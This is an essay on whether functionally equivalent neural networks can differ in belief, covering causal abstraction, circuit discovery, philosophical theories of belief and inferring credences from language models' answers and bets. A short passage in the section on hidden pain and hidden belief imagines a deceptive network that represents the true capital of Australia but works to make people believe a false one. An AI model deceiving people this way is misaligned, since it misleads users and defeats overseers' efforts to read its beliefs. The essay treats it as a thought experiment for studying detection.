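In the XOR network, each variable had its own neurons. Larger networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first map a layer's activations to new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear and, in practice, little more than a rotation.

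Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every network then matches every algorithm for its task perfectly, provided that

1. the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can;
2. different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
3. for every layer and every possible answer, some activations in that layer lead to that answer;
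4. the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer;
5. the network solves the task.

XOR illustrates the idea of the proof. We number the four inputs from 1 to 4. Since the layer keeps them distinct, we can choose a map that gives input 1 the coordinates (1, 1), input 2 the coordinates (2, 2), and so on. Either coordinate identifies the input, so we can use it to work out any value the algorithm would compute. We can therefore declare that the first coordinate represents "A or B".

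Putting the first coordinate from input 2 into a run on input 1 gives (2, 1), a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. We have not yet assigned activations to this combination, so we can pick ones that make the rest of the network give the same answer as the algorithm after the same swap. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction layer by layer, and because activations are real numbers, there are always enough unused ones.

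The agreement is perfect because the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers, which the network merely passes on. This is a serious problem for attributing beliefs by this method. With an unrestricted map, the same network would match both an algorithm that has a variable for whether a statement is true and one that has no such variable.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a task called indirect object identification, in which a model is given text such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to" and should continue with "Ana". With a flexible nonlinear map, language models reached an IIA of 100% even when their weights were random and they could not do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because it applies only to networks that solve the task. With a linear map, only a fully trained model came close to 100%.

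Restricting the map to linear functions, such as rotations, prevents it from storing a table of answers. But the restriction assumes that the network encodes each variable linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode some grammatical structure nonlinearly. They also trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of items were both matching or both mismatched. Linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the first two layers but did much worse in the third, while a nonlinear map found them almost perfectly in all three. The nonlinear map's IIA score would be the same whether the third layer contained the comparisons in a nonlinear form or the map computed them itself.

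Testing the map on new material helps more. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with different names, its IIA was low. A map that captures how the network represents the order of two names should work regardless of which names they are. This test would exclude many maps that work by memorizing, but more than one map could still pass.

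### Different circuits for one mechanism

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers look for them with automated methods. These methods estimate how much the output would change if a given connection carried activations from a different prompt, and keep the connections with the largest effects. Each run returns one circuit, which papers often call "the" circuit for the task.

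Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this practice on a copying task. The model reads a series of unrelated words, later sees the start of the series again and has to supply the word that came next. They changed only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five models in the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

In the largest model, two circuits for words of similar frequency shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different frequency bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable, and it appeared in all five models. At first sight, this suggested that the models had separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

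The circuits differed less in function than in their connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band and added them to a core shared by all. These connections helped with words from other bands 81–97% as much as with words from their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked. Even repeating the extraction with new words from the same band changed the circuit. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three attempts, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other attempts' test prompts as on its own.

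The simplest explanation is redundancy. If a network has several routes that can carry the same information, a method that removes as many connections as possible will keep only one. Small differences in the prompts may determine which one it keeps, even though the network hasn't changed.

Tests that are too weak could also produce a null result like this, so the researchers checked their procedure on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from memory. The procedure detected the difference in all six models in which the two rules were known to use different parts, but it could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points. A common, looser way of testing circuits also keeps all the other connections that leave the selected components. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy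 of the shared core by 85 percentage points, enough to make an inadequate circuit look almost complete.

### Different mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite mistake is to treat two mechanisms as one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. They scored each circuit on a scale where 1 meant it matched the whole model and 0 meant it did no better than an empty circuit. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model apparently handles the two tasks differently. They then extracted a single circuit from an equal mix of both kinds of prompt. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as well as the specialized circuits did on their own tasks. A researcher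 who saw only those scores could not tell that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

The same thing might happen unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found for one variant worked on another. Across three models, both circuits worked on the other's variant in 43 of 136 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Only the last group is strong evidence of different mechanisms, because when transfer works one way, one circuit may just contain the other's mechanism plus something more. Still, some one-way failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

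Overlap between circuits (shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit) was also a poor predictor of whether they transferred in both directions. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that did and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction. Researchers have to run each circuit on the other's inputs to decide whether the two implement the same mechanism.

### How much a circuit reveals about its task

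If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, most of it should recur across examples of that task, and removing it should harm that task more than others. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties on six tasks and five models. They built some circuits from attention heads and each layer's feed-forward network, and others from individual neurons.

| | Large components | Individual neurons |
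|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit made up of parts that recur in at least half the examples | 89% or 78% | About 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost on a task from removing its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 29 or 27 points |

Each cell gives two figures, one for each method of scoring the parts. Circuits made of large components were stable but not very specific to the task. Removing the circuit for arithmetic, for instance, could harm an unrelated task about as much as arithmetic itself. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but hardly any of their neurons recurred across examples. Li and Subramani suggest that large components may perform general functions that every task needs. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were the small networks inside layers.

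The scoring methods also produced different component-level circuits for the same task, with an overlap of only 0.23. The circuits that one of these methods produced for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so in this comparison the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices affect what an analyst would report. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to work out who received the object. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a connection and how to measure success, using only options from published software. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and its place in the network. Of the 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement.

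Pairs of these combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in the early layers. The second most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mainly in the late layers. When Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27%. The rate for randomly chosen circuits of matching sizes was 38%, so the method does better than chance, but two competent analysts could easily contradict each other.

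Mahale also disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. The median pair shared only 4% of its connections, and the circuits agreed in what they did barely more than chance would predict (0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The copying experiment compared different things, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, and in all but their smallest model every circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten connections out of 32,491. More than half qualified on comprehensiveness, which normally measures how much damage removing a circuit does, not what the circuit can do alone. Removing either of two circuits could do damage even if neither can do the task, and there would then be little reason to expect them to behave alike in isolation. Mahale's result is therefore better evidence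 that analysts will disagree than that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for this task. It also covers only one small model and one task.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One response is that explanations do not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, even if another explanation works equally well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

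This is a sensible standard for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but it is less useful for questions about belief. If two explanations of a chatbot are equally predictive, but only one includes a variable for whether its statement is true, we cannot tell from their success whether the chatbot keeps track of the truth. We would need a further intervention on which their predictions differed, or a reason to think that the question had no definite answer.

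Others want to reduce the number of acceptable explanations. An obvious first step is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single one out. They find a stricter form of causal abstraction more promising, in which an explanation must account for the whole network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out. A circuit that omitted a working backup route would presumably fail this test. They also point to a proposal by Martina Vilas and colleagues to judge an explanation by several criteria together, as neuroscientists do.

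The experiments with language models suggest what some of those criteria could be. An explanation should hold for names or words that the analyst did not use to find it. Researchers can repeat an extraction and keep only the connections that appear in most attempts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups that seem to use similar parts of the model, then looking for a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right because the scores the groups are based on depend heavily on the method.

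It may also be possible to compare two networks without first settling on an explanation of either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two networks interpretively equivalent if they share an interpretation, and offer a way to estimate this without writing the interpretation down. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This avoids inferring different mechanisms just because two circuits look different. However, their conditions for equivalence depend on how similar the networks' representations are, and this similarity can vary greatly even between functionally equivalent networks. Low similarity between two networks would therefore mean little unless it was also low compared with the similarities found among networks known to work in the same way.

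## Which internal differences are differences of belief

Functionally equivalent networks can store different information, represent their inputs differently and follow different algorithms. Whether any of these is a difference of belief depends on what a belief is, and the main theories imply different answers.

### Four theories of belief

Suppose two functionally equivalent networks both output that the Sun has fewer than 127 planets. One stores this fact separately, while the other stores only that there are eight planets and works out the answer each time.

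According to *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if we don't know what goes on inside his head. By this standard, both networks believe there are fewer than 127 planets.

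In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a version of superficialism that counts dispositions to draw inferences and to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, as well as dispositions to behave, but excludes neural states and low-level architecture. His main argument is practical. We want to know whether a friend finds plaid dungarees hideous because we want to know how she would react to a pair, outwardly and inwardly. If we used different words for people who shared these dispositions but had different architectures, we would soon need a third word for what they had in common, and we would use that word most.

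*Interpretationism* also starts from behaviour. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief if attributing it, along with other beliefs and desires, reveals a pattern that would otherwise be hard to see. Someone who boards up her windows and stocks up on food is easier to understand if we assume she believes a hurricane may be coming. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who has to make sense of a speaker of an unknown language from what the speaker does. Either approach would treat the two networks alike. But Chalmers points out that David Lewis gave the interpreter all the physical facts about a person, not just the behaviour. Lewis's interpreter could see that the networks differ inside, and would have to decide whether the difference mattered.

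*Representationalism* holds that a belief requires an internal representation that plays the right role. Jerry Fodor thought these representations were sentences in a "language of thought". Fred Dretske thought they were states whose function is to track some feature of the world. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that track north and so guide them away from water with too much oxygen. Dretske did not think these bacteria had beliefs, because he thought beliefs require many such systems working together and some learning.

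Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that only stored representations are beliefs, so the storing network would believe that there are fewer than 127 planets and the deriving network would not. They propose telling the two cases apart in people by response time, because inferring an answer takes longer than retrieving a stored belief. This test is hard to apply to a transformer, which passes every token through the same number of layers whether it retrieves an answer or derives it.

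*Functionalism* defines a belief by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Functional equivalence is a weaker condition than sameness in the functionalist's sense, because it covers only inputs and outputs. A hard drive can be made of plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it does the right job in a computer, and functionalists say the same of beliefs. Whether both networks have the belief depends on how functionalists specify its job. If the job is to produce the right answers and inferences about planets, both networks have the belief. If a dedicated state has to cause those answers, only the storing network has it.

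According to some theories, what a system believes depends partly on facts outside it. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there call that liquid "water", so the beliefs they express with the word are not about H₂O. Two networks with identical weights could also have different beliefs if one had learned from Earth's texts and the other from Twin Earth's, even if the texts matched word for word. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could often avoid this problem by replacing "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". That seems reasonable for most practical questions, such as whether a chatbot is lying about the capital of Australia, because the answers rarely depend on differences like the one between Earth and Twin Earth.

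### Hidden pain and hidden belief

*Brains and Behavior* (Putnam, 1965) argues against logical behaviourism, the view that statements about the mind can be translated into statements about actual and possible behaviour. Putnam compared pain to polio. After researchers discovered the polio virus, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease, because "polio" named whatever normally caused the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. In the same way, pain is whatever normally causes people to wince and cry out.

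Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves not to wince or scream. They admit to being in pain, but only in a pleasant, even voice. A behaviourist could reply that they would show pain if someone talked them out of their ideology. Putnam's next example, the "X-worlders", rules out this reply. They never admit to feeling pain and pretend not to know the word. In a passage quoted in *Some objections to behaviorism*, Putnam says that logical behaviourism is mistaken if this story is not self-contradictory. To make the hypothesis testable, Putnam added brain waves that reveal the X-worlders' unspoken thoughts.

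The argument is harder to make when behaviour includes responses to every counterfactual input. If some threat, drug or line of reasoning would make the X-worlders admit their pain, they differ in behaviour from people who feel nothing, and the argument fails. If nothing would, they are behaviourally equivalent to such people, and the argument works only if we are willing to say that they are in pain anyway. Many people are willing, because they know from their own case that pain is more than its expression, but it is less obvious that belief is more than its expression.

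People with different beliefs can act the same way, because what they do also depends on their desires. Imagine an honest network that represents Sydney as Australia's capital and says so. A deceptive network represents Canberra as the capital but aims to convince people that the capital is Sydney. To be functionally equivalent to the honest network, it must respond the same way to questions about where parliament sits, to offers of a reward for the truth, and to any new evidence. In effect, it must work out each time what the honest network would say.

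We could then change the deceptive network's representation from Canberra to Melbourne without changing any of its answers. The representation guides nothing, so it is not a belief on the provisional definition. A representationalist might still count it as a belief, because it would start to guide the answers if further training removed the aim to deceive. Such a pair might therefore not be equivalent under training.

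A deceptive network could label statements as true or false and assert the ones it labels false. Reversing a label would then reverse the answer, so the labels guide the output. But it is unclear why we should read the label on the asserted statements as "false". If we read it as "true", the network is honest. We cannot tell which reading is right from the outputs alone, so we would need other evidence, such as how the network uses the labels in its own reasoning.

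### A machine that looks up its replies

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), noticed a gap in arguments like Putnam's. Someone could perfectly pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly pretend to be intelligent. Standard objections to behaviourism therefore leave open whether a capacity for intelligent conversation is enough for intelligence.

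Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block concludes that the only intelligence it displays is that of the programmers who compiled the list.

The machine produces no replies after an hour, so it does not match a person on every possible input. But a table could match a language model on every input, because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. The table would need a row for each possible prompt, listing the probabilities of the next token. Nobody could build a table with that many rows, but it would be functionally equivalent to the model by definition.

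Some critics reply that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. This reply cannot apply to the table, because its linguistic behaviour is identical to the model's. Others accept that such a system would have the relevant mental states. Schwitzgebel notes that, on purely behavioural views, even a solid block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted as a believer would.

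A better reason to deny that the table has beliefs is that its answers have no common source. Its replies to "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Where does Australia's parliament sit?" come from separate rows, and changing one does not affect the other. A network may use the same stored information for both. Some views hold that a belief requires a stored representation, or a single state used in many inferences. On those views, the network could have a belief that the table lacks. Further training could also make their outputs differ, because a training example would change only one row of the table but could change many of the network's answers.

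Block did not think that every difference in processing mattered to intelligence. He imagined that Martians reason by translating sentences into an artificial language that makes their logical form explicit, while humans reason directly in English. He called it "crude human chauvinism" to deny on that basis that the Martians are intelligent. The storing and deriving networks both use stored information to answer new questions, so the lookup machine gives little support to the idea that they differ in belief.

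### Translations that fit all the behaviour

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine compared speakers of the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The bushes have the same outward shape but different twigs and branches inside. Quine thought that facts about meaning had to show in how people were disposed to speak, so he would not have treated these hidden differences as differences in meaning.

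Quine also argued that even all of a speaker's dispositions might not settle what the speaker means. A linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and a translator who preferred the second could make it fit by translating other words differently. Quine held that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers were disposed to say and still conflict with each other, and that neither would be the correct one.

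Quine argued that conflicting translation manuals could fit all of a speaker's dispositions to speak, so by his argument, testing a network on more inputs would not settle what it believes. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence always underdetermines theories, in physics as well as translation, and that this does not mean there is no fact to discover. If Chomsky is right, facts about the brain could favour one manual over another, and facts about a network's activations could favour one account of its beliefs over another.

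Quine's argument does not show that functionally equivalent networks differ in belief. Any interpretation that fits one network's outputs also fits the other's, so if only outputs count, the two have the same acceptable interpretations. Identical outputs could therefore imply that two networks are alike in belief without determining what either believes.

### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a thought log that would record a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. The attitude matters as much as the content. A system that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that wants an earthquake, although both represent the same event.

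Chalmers wants to derive the log from a network's computational facts, including its weights, activations, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its environment. Philosophers have proposed two main ways to derive what a state represents from such facts. A state might represent whatever it carries information about, or whatever it is used for in later processing and behaviour. Most theorists now combine the two conditions, and the idle truth-tracking neuron from the first section would meet only the information condition.

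The method considers facts about a network's internals, so it could produce different logs for functionally equivalent networks. Chalmers does not require that belief be a basic part of the network's design, or that the network have a mind. "Generalized" attitudes can include maps and even a thermostat's representation of the temperature.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses arguments from Quine and Davidson against this project. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of a system, there is no unique log of them to recover, and any log will depend on the interpreter's choices. Those who want a unique log must either give up interpretationism or defend stricter constraints on interpretation.

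This is a serious objection to a log that claims to list *the* system's beliefs, but a more modest log could record only what all the acceptable interpretations share, just as the equation x + y = 5 fixes the sum but neither number. For example, it might record that a network treats two sentences as equivalent without specifying which of two translations captures them. How useful this would be depends on how much the interpretations have in common, which nobody has measured for a large language model.

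### Stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of every major theory they consider. They are less sure that the models have beliefs, because nearly every theory also requires beliefs to have some connection to action. A coding agent that makes a plan, runs tests and revises its work seems to have beliefs about the code and a desire to make it function. But its goals come from the user, and its behaviour reflects a mixture of pretraining, later training and instructions that may not form a coherent set of desires.

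They see instability as the most serious threat. A small change in wording can change what a model says, which makes it hard to attribute a single set of beliefs to the model. Representations that guide behaviour under one wording but not another may not be beliefs either, so instability is also a problem for representationalism.

Schwitzgebel treats instability in a model's answers as a reason to attribute beliefs fact by fact. To set aside the question of consciousness, Schwitzgebel introduces "belief\*", which requires only the right behaviour and inferences. A model has a belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it says so consistently, relies on it when answering related questions, rarely denies it and doesn't abandon it without new evidence. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this standard when Schwitzgebel asked which element is two places to the right of manganese. It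 answered iron, then worked out in the same reply that the answer was cobalt. Newer models may well do better on this example, but the approach would still apply wherever their answers vary.

### Belief and acceptance

Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists have an easier task than interpretationists because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) reply that even complete access may not be enough. One reason they give is that philosophers distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for some practical purpose. An engineer might believe that a bridge can carry 20 tonnes but accept a limit of 10 when deciding which lorries to let across.

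Acceptances guide behaviour and have to be fairly consistent with one another, so an internal state could meet many of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed criteria for belief and still be an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that beliefs, unlike acceptances, respond to evidence and do not vary with the practical context. If the engineer's limit rises when only empty lorries are waiting, although nobody has learned anything new about the bridge, it was an acceptance. A tester could likewise vary the evidence in a prompt with the stakes fixed, then vary the stakes with the evidence fixed.

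Functionally equivalent networks would respond identically to this test, because stakes and evidence are both part of the input. The distinction therefore does not show that such networks can differ in belief. But it does mean that finding a representation in one context is weak evidence of belief, however well the representation predicts the output there.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with behaviour across many prompts, tools and conversation histories, and to use internal methods alongside it. They borrow an example from neuroscience, in which scientists studying weakly electric fish first tested them with electrical signals that covered the whole body. The scientists did not realize that prey produce narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied those narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism. The example is a good argument for letting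 behaviour guide the search, but the scientists still had to look inside the fish to find the filter, so it does not support studying behaviour alone.

### Who holds the belief

A belief needs a believer, and with a language model there are at least three candidates.

One possible holder of a belief is the trained network itself. Philosophers distinguish a *dispositional* belief, which a person has even while asleep, from an *occurrent* one, which is active at the moment. Chalmers suggests that weights encode dispositional attitudes and activations encode occurrent ones. The weights would then hold a belief about Canberra even when nobody is using the model.

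Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and one writing poetry has no interest in chess. This would explain some of the instability, because different agents can disagree without contradicting themselves. It also helps address the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that beliefs must be able to change in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, since activations change during a conversation, a model could have occurrent beliefs by Helton's standard even if what its weights store does not qualify.

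The third candidate is a persona, the character whose voice the model writes in. A model playing a medieval astronomer will say that the Sun goes around the Earth. The astronomer believes this in the way that characters in novels have beliefs, but the statement alone isn't enough evidence that the network believes it. The same problem is harder to notice with a chatbot's usual assistant persona. When the assistant says something false, the network may represent it as true, or may only predict that the assistant would say it.

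The relevant grade of equivalence depends on what counts as the believer. If the believer is a conversation, its dispositions depend only on its predictive state, so two conversations could match even if the networks running them would differ on other prompts. Further training would then replace the believer rather than teach it. If the believer is the trained network, further training looks more like learning, and a difference that appears only after that training could be a difference in how the network is disposed to revise its beliefs.

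Personas also depend on the prompt, and functionally equivalent networks will produce the same ones. One network might still represent the truth separately from what the character says, while the other represents only the character's opinions. Both would have to give the same answers when the user ended the role play.

### What each view requires a method to measure

| View of belief | Can functionally equivalent networks differ in belief? | What a method has to measure |
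|---|---|---|
| Outward dispositions, as in belief\* | No | Answers and inferences across many prompts, and whether they stay stable when only the wording or the stakes change |
| Dispositions that include conscious experience | Only if their experiences differ | The same, plus conscious experience, for which there is no agreed test |
| Interpretation of behaviour | No, though what they believe may be indeterminate | How well different sets of beliefs and desires explain the behaviour, and what the best ones share |
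| Internal representation | Yes | What a stored state represents, and whether the network uses it as a belief |
| Functional role | Depends on how finely the theory defines the role | How internal states affect one another and the output |
| Content that depends on history or environment | Yes, even if their weights are identical | Where the training data came from and what it was about, as well as the network itself |

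A tester who sees only outputs can attempt the measurements for outward dispositions and interpretation, although no set of tests could cover every prompt. Measuring internal representation and functional role would also require reading and changing the activations. The tester would still have to decide in advance what counts as using a state as a belief, because something can guide action without being a belief, as the engineer's 10-tonne limit guides which lorries cross the bridge.

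## Inferring beliefs from answers and choices

A tester who sees only a system's outputs has to infer its beliefs from what it says and chooses. Economists face the same task with people and have traditionally inferred people's beliefs from how they bet. But whether someone takes a bet depends on what they value as well as what they believe.

### Belief and value in a bet

Suppose someone is indifferent to a bet that pays $1 if an event E happens and costs $1 if it doesn't. They may think E is as likely as not, or they may have a credence (degree of belief) of 1/3 in E and value money twice as much if E happens. In the second case, the gain is half as likely as the loss but matters twice as much, so the bet is still worth nothing to them.

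Offering more bets on E does not help. Consider a bet that pays x if E happens and y if it doesn't, with losses as negative numbers. To someone with a credence of 1/2 who values money equally either way, it is worth

½ · x + ½ · y = ½(x + y).

To someone with a credence of 1/3 who values money twice as much if E happens, it is worth

⅓ · 2x + ⅔ · y = ⅔(x + y).

Two people can have different credences in E and still rank all bets on it alike, if both prefer whichever bet has the larger x + y, where x is the payout if E happens and y is the payout if it doesn't. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, sets out the general result. We can replace a person's credences with any others that give every outcome some chance, and keep their preferences between bets the same by rescaling how much money is worth to them in each outcome. Their choices between bets therefore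 reveal how credence multiplied by value compares across outcomes, but not credence or value alone.

The usual way to remove the ambiguity is to assume *state-independent utility*, which means that a given sum is worth the same to the person whatever happens. This assumption can be badly wrong when people care about the outcome. Tsakas gives the example of a woman who privately thinks her paralysed husband has a 10% chance of recovering. She would pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money were worth the same to her either way, this would imply that she thought he had a 90% chance of recovering. But she values money 81 times as much if he recovers, because they could then spend it together. Paying her for accuracy would not reveal her belief either, because under a standard payment rule she would do best by reporting 90%. Leonard Savage,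 who helped found the theory, wrote that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

Tsakas proposes a different kind of bet. Suppose the woman learns that her husband has received either a new drug or a placebo, with equal probability. She cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she has no reason to care which he was given. We can therefore offer her bets on whether he got the placebo, some that count only if he recovers and others that count only if he doesn't, without her hopes distorting the result. Say these bets show that her credence in the placebo is 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to the known 50%, so she must give him a 20% chance of recovering overall. Her credence that he recovers if given the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 10%. The placebo does nothing, so this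 is also the chance of recovery she gave him before she heard about the drug.

Two people who agree on every bet on E but have different credences would disagree on some bets of this kind, so they are only sample equivalent. The method still needs an assumption about what the person values, but the woman is much more likely to be indifferent to the placebo than to her husband's recovery.

### One number behind sixteen answers

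It is even less clear what a language model values, so Smolin and Wilder avoided assuming particular values at the outset. They asked whether an observer could predict a model's answers to many different questions from a single number for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief.

The models judged 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to decide whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For every case, each model answered sixteen questions in separate prompts.

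| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a probability | 3 | How likely is this patient to have kidney disease? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen the patient if the probability is at least 20% |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |

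The last three examples are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result, because "yes" is the better choice in each when the probability is above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden number z and let it range from 0 to 1. For each decision, they assume that

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each question has its own a and b, and b must be positive. If a = 2.2 and b = 2, for instance, the model says yes 10% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% of the time when z is 0.25, and 90% of the time when z is 0.5. Its threshold for this question is then 0.25. When the question asks for a numerical probability, the formula instead has the answers scatter around z.

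They estimated a and b for every question from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used z to predict the others. One version of the test used the three probability reports to predict the thirteen decisions, and another used the decisions to predict the reports. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ranked correctly (guessing would give 0.5).

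For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in the answers (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. For the best models, the predictions also worked in a domain not used to estimate the formula, even when the type of decision was also new. A single numerical probability from these models gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined, so asking for one was a good way to measure z.

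### Why the formula has to be simple

The restrictions on the formula make this result informative. Without them, one number could encode any behaviour. We could write a model's thirteen decisions about a patient as a string of 1s and 0s, put a decimal point in front, and call the result z. A rule that read off the fifth digit would predict the fifth decision perfectly, even if the model had answered at random, because z would just be a record of the answers.

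Requiring b to be positive rules this out, because a patient with a higher z must then be more likely to get a yes on every question. No values of z could fit a model that reliably recommended screening for Ann but not Bob, yet reliably bet that Bob had the disease but not that Ann did. The formula also assumes that, once we know z, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another.

These restrictions come from decision theory. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that roughly maximize some utility, with random variation in their choices. They proved that such an agent's belief must contain all the information about the outcome that its choices reveal, and that as the agent assigns the event a higher probability, its choices must shift towards actions that are better if the event happens. Neither condition requires us to know the utility,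 but the utility must depend only on the action and the outcome. If it could also depend on the patient's profile, we could explain any decision by saying that the agent happened to like making that decision for that patient.

A simple formula could also fail by being too rigid. Smolin and Wilder tested this by trying a more flexible curve in place of the straight line, and then two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

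The formula does not fully separate belief from value. Suppose the model's true degree of belief is not z but w, where logit(w) = logit(z) − 1. If we added b to each a, the formula would fit every decision exactly as well as before. We can therefore infer from the decisions which patients the model considers more likely to be ill, but not how likely. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that z equals the model's reported probability on average. If a model exaggerated every risk in its reports but not in its decisions, its z would be too high, and so would the estimated thresholds for its decisions.

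There is some evidence against this kind of exaggeration in strong models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, had thresholds close to the ones in its instructions. If it had overstated its beliefs only in its reports, an instructed threshold of 20% should have appeared higher in the data. This reasoning assumes that the model adopted the instructed costs and payoffs as its own, an assumption that plays the same role here as state-independent utility does for people.

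### Good predictions and the inside of the network

A single z that predicts sixteen answers need not correspond to a single state in the network. A lookup table copied from a successful model would give the same answers. A network could also answer consistently by working out the patient's risk from scratch for each question, in a different part of the network each time, as long as it reached similar conclusions. All sixteen prompts contain the same patient's age, weight and medical history, which alone could make the answers agree.

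In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. Answers given after the same reasoning also generally predicted one another better than answers given after different reasoning did. This supports the view that a conversation, and not only the trained network, can hold a belief. It also means that part of what z measures can be in text the model has just written, which anyone can read.

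Interpretationists count a system as a believer if beliefs make good sense of its behaviour, so they treat the predictions as direct evidence of belief. Representationalists see them as a reason to look for a state that behaves like z.

### Probabilities that do not add up

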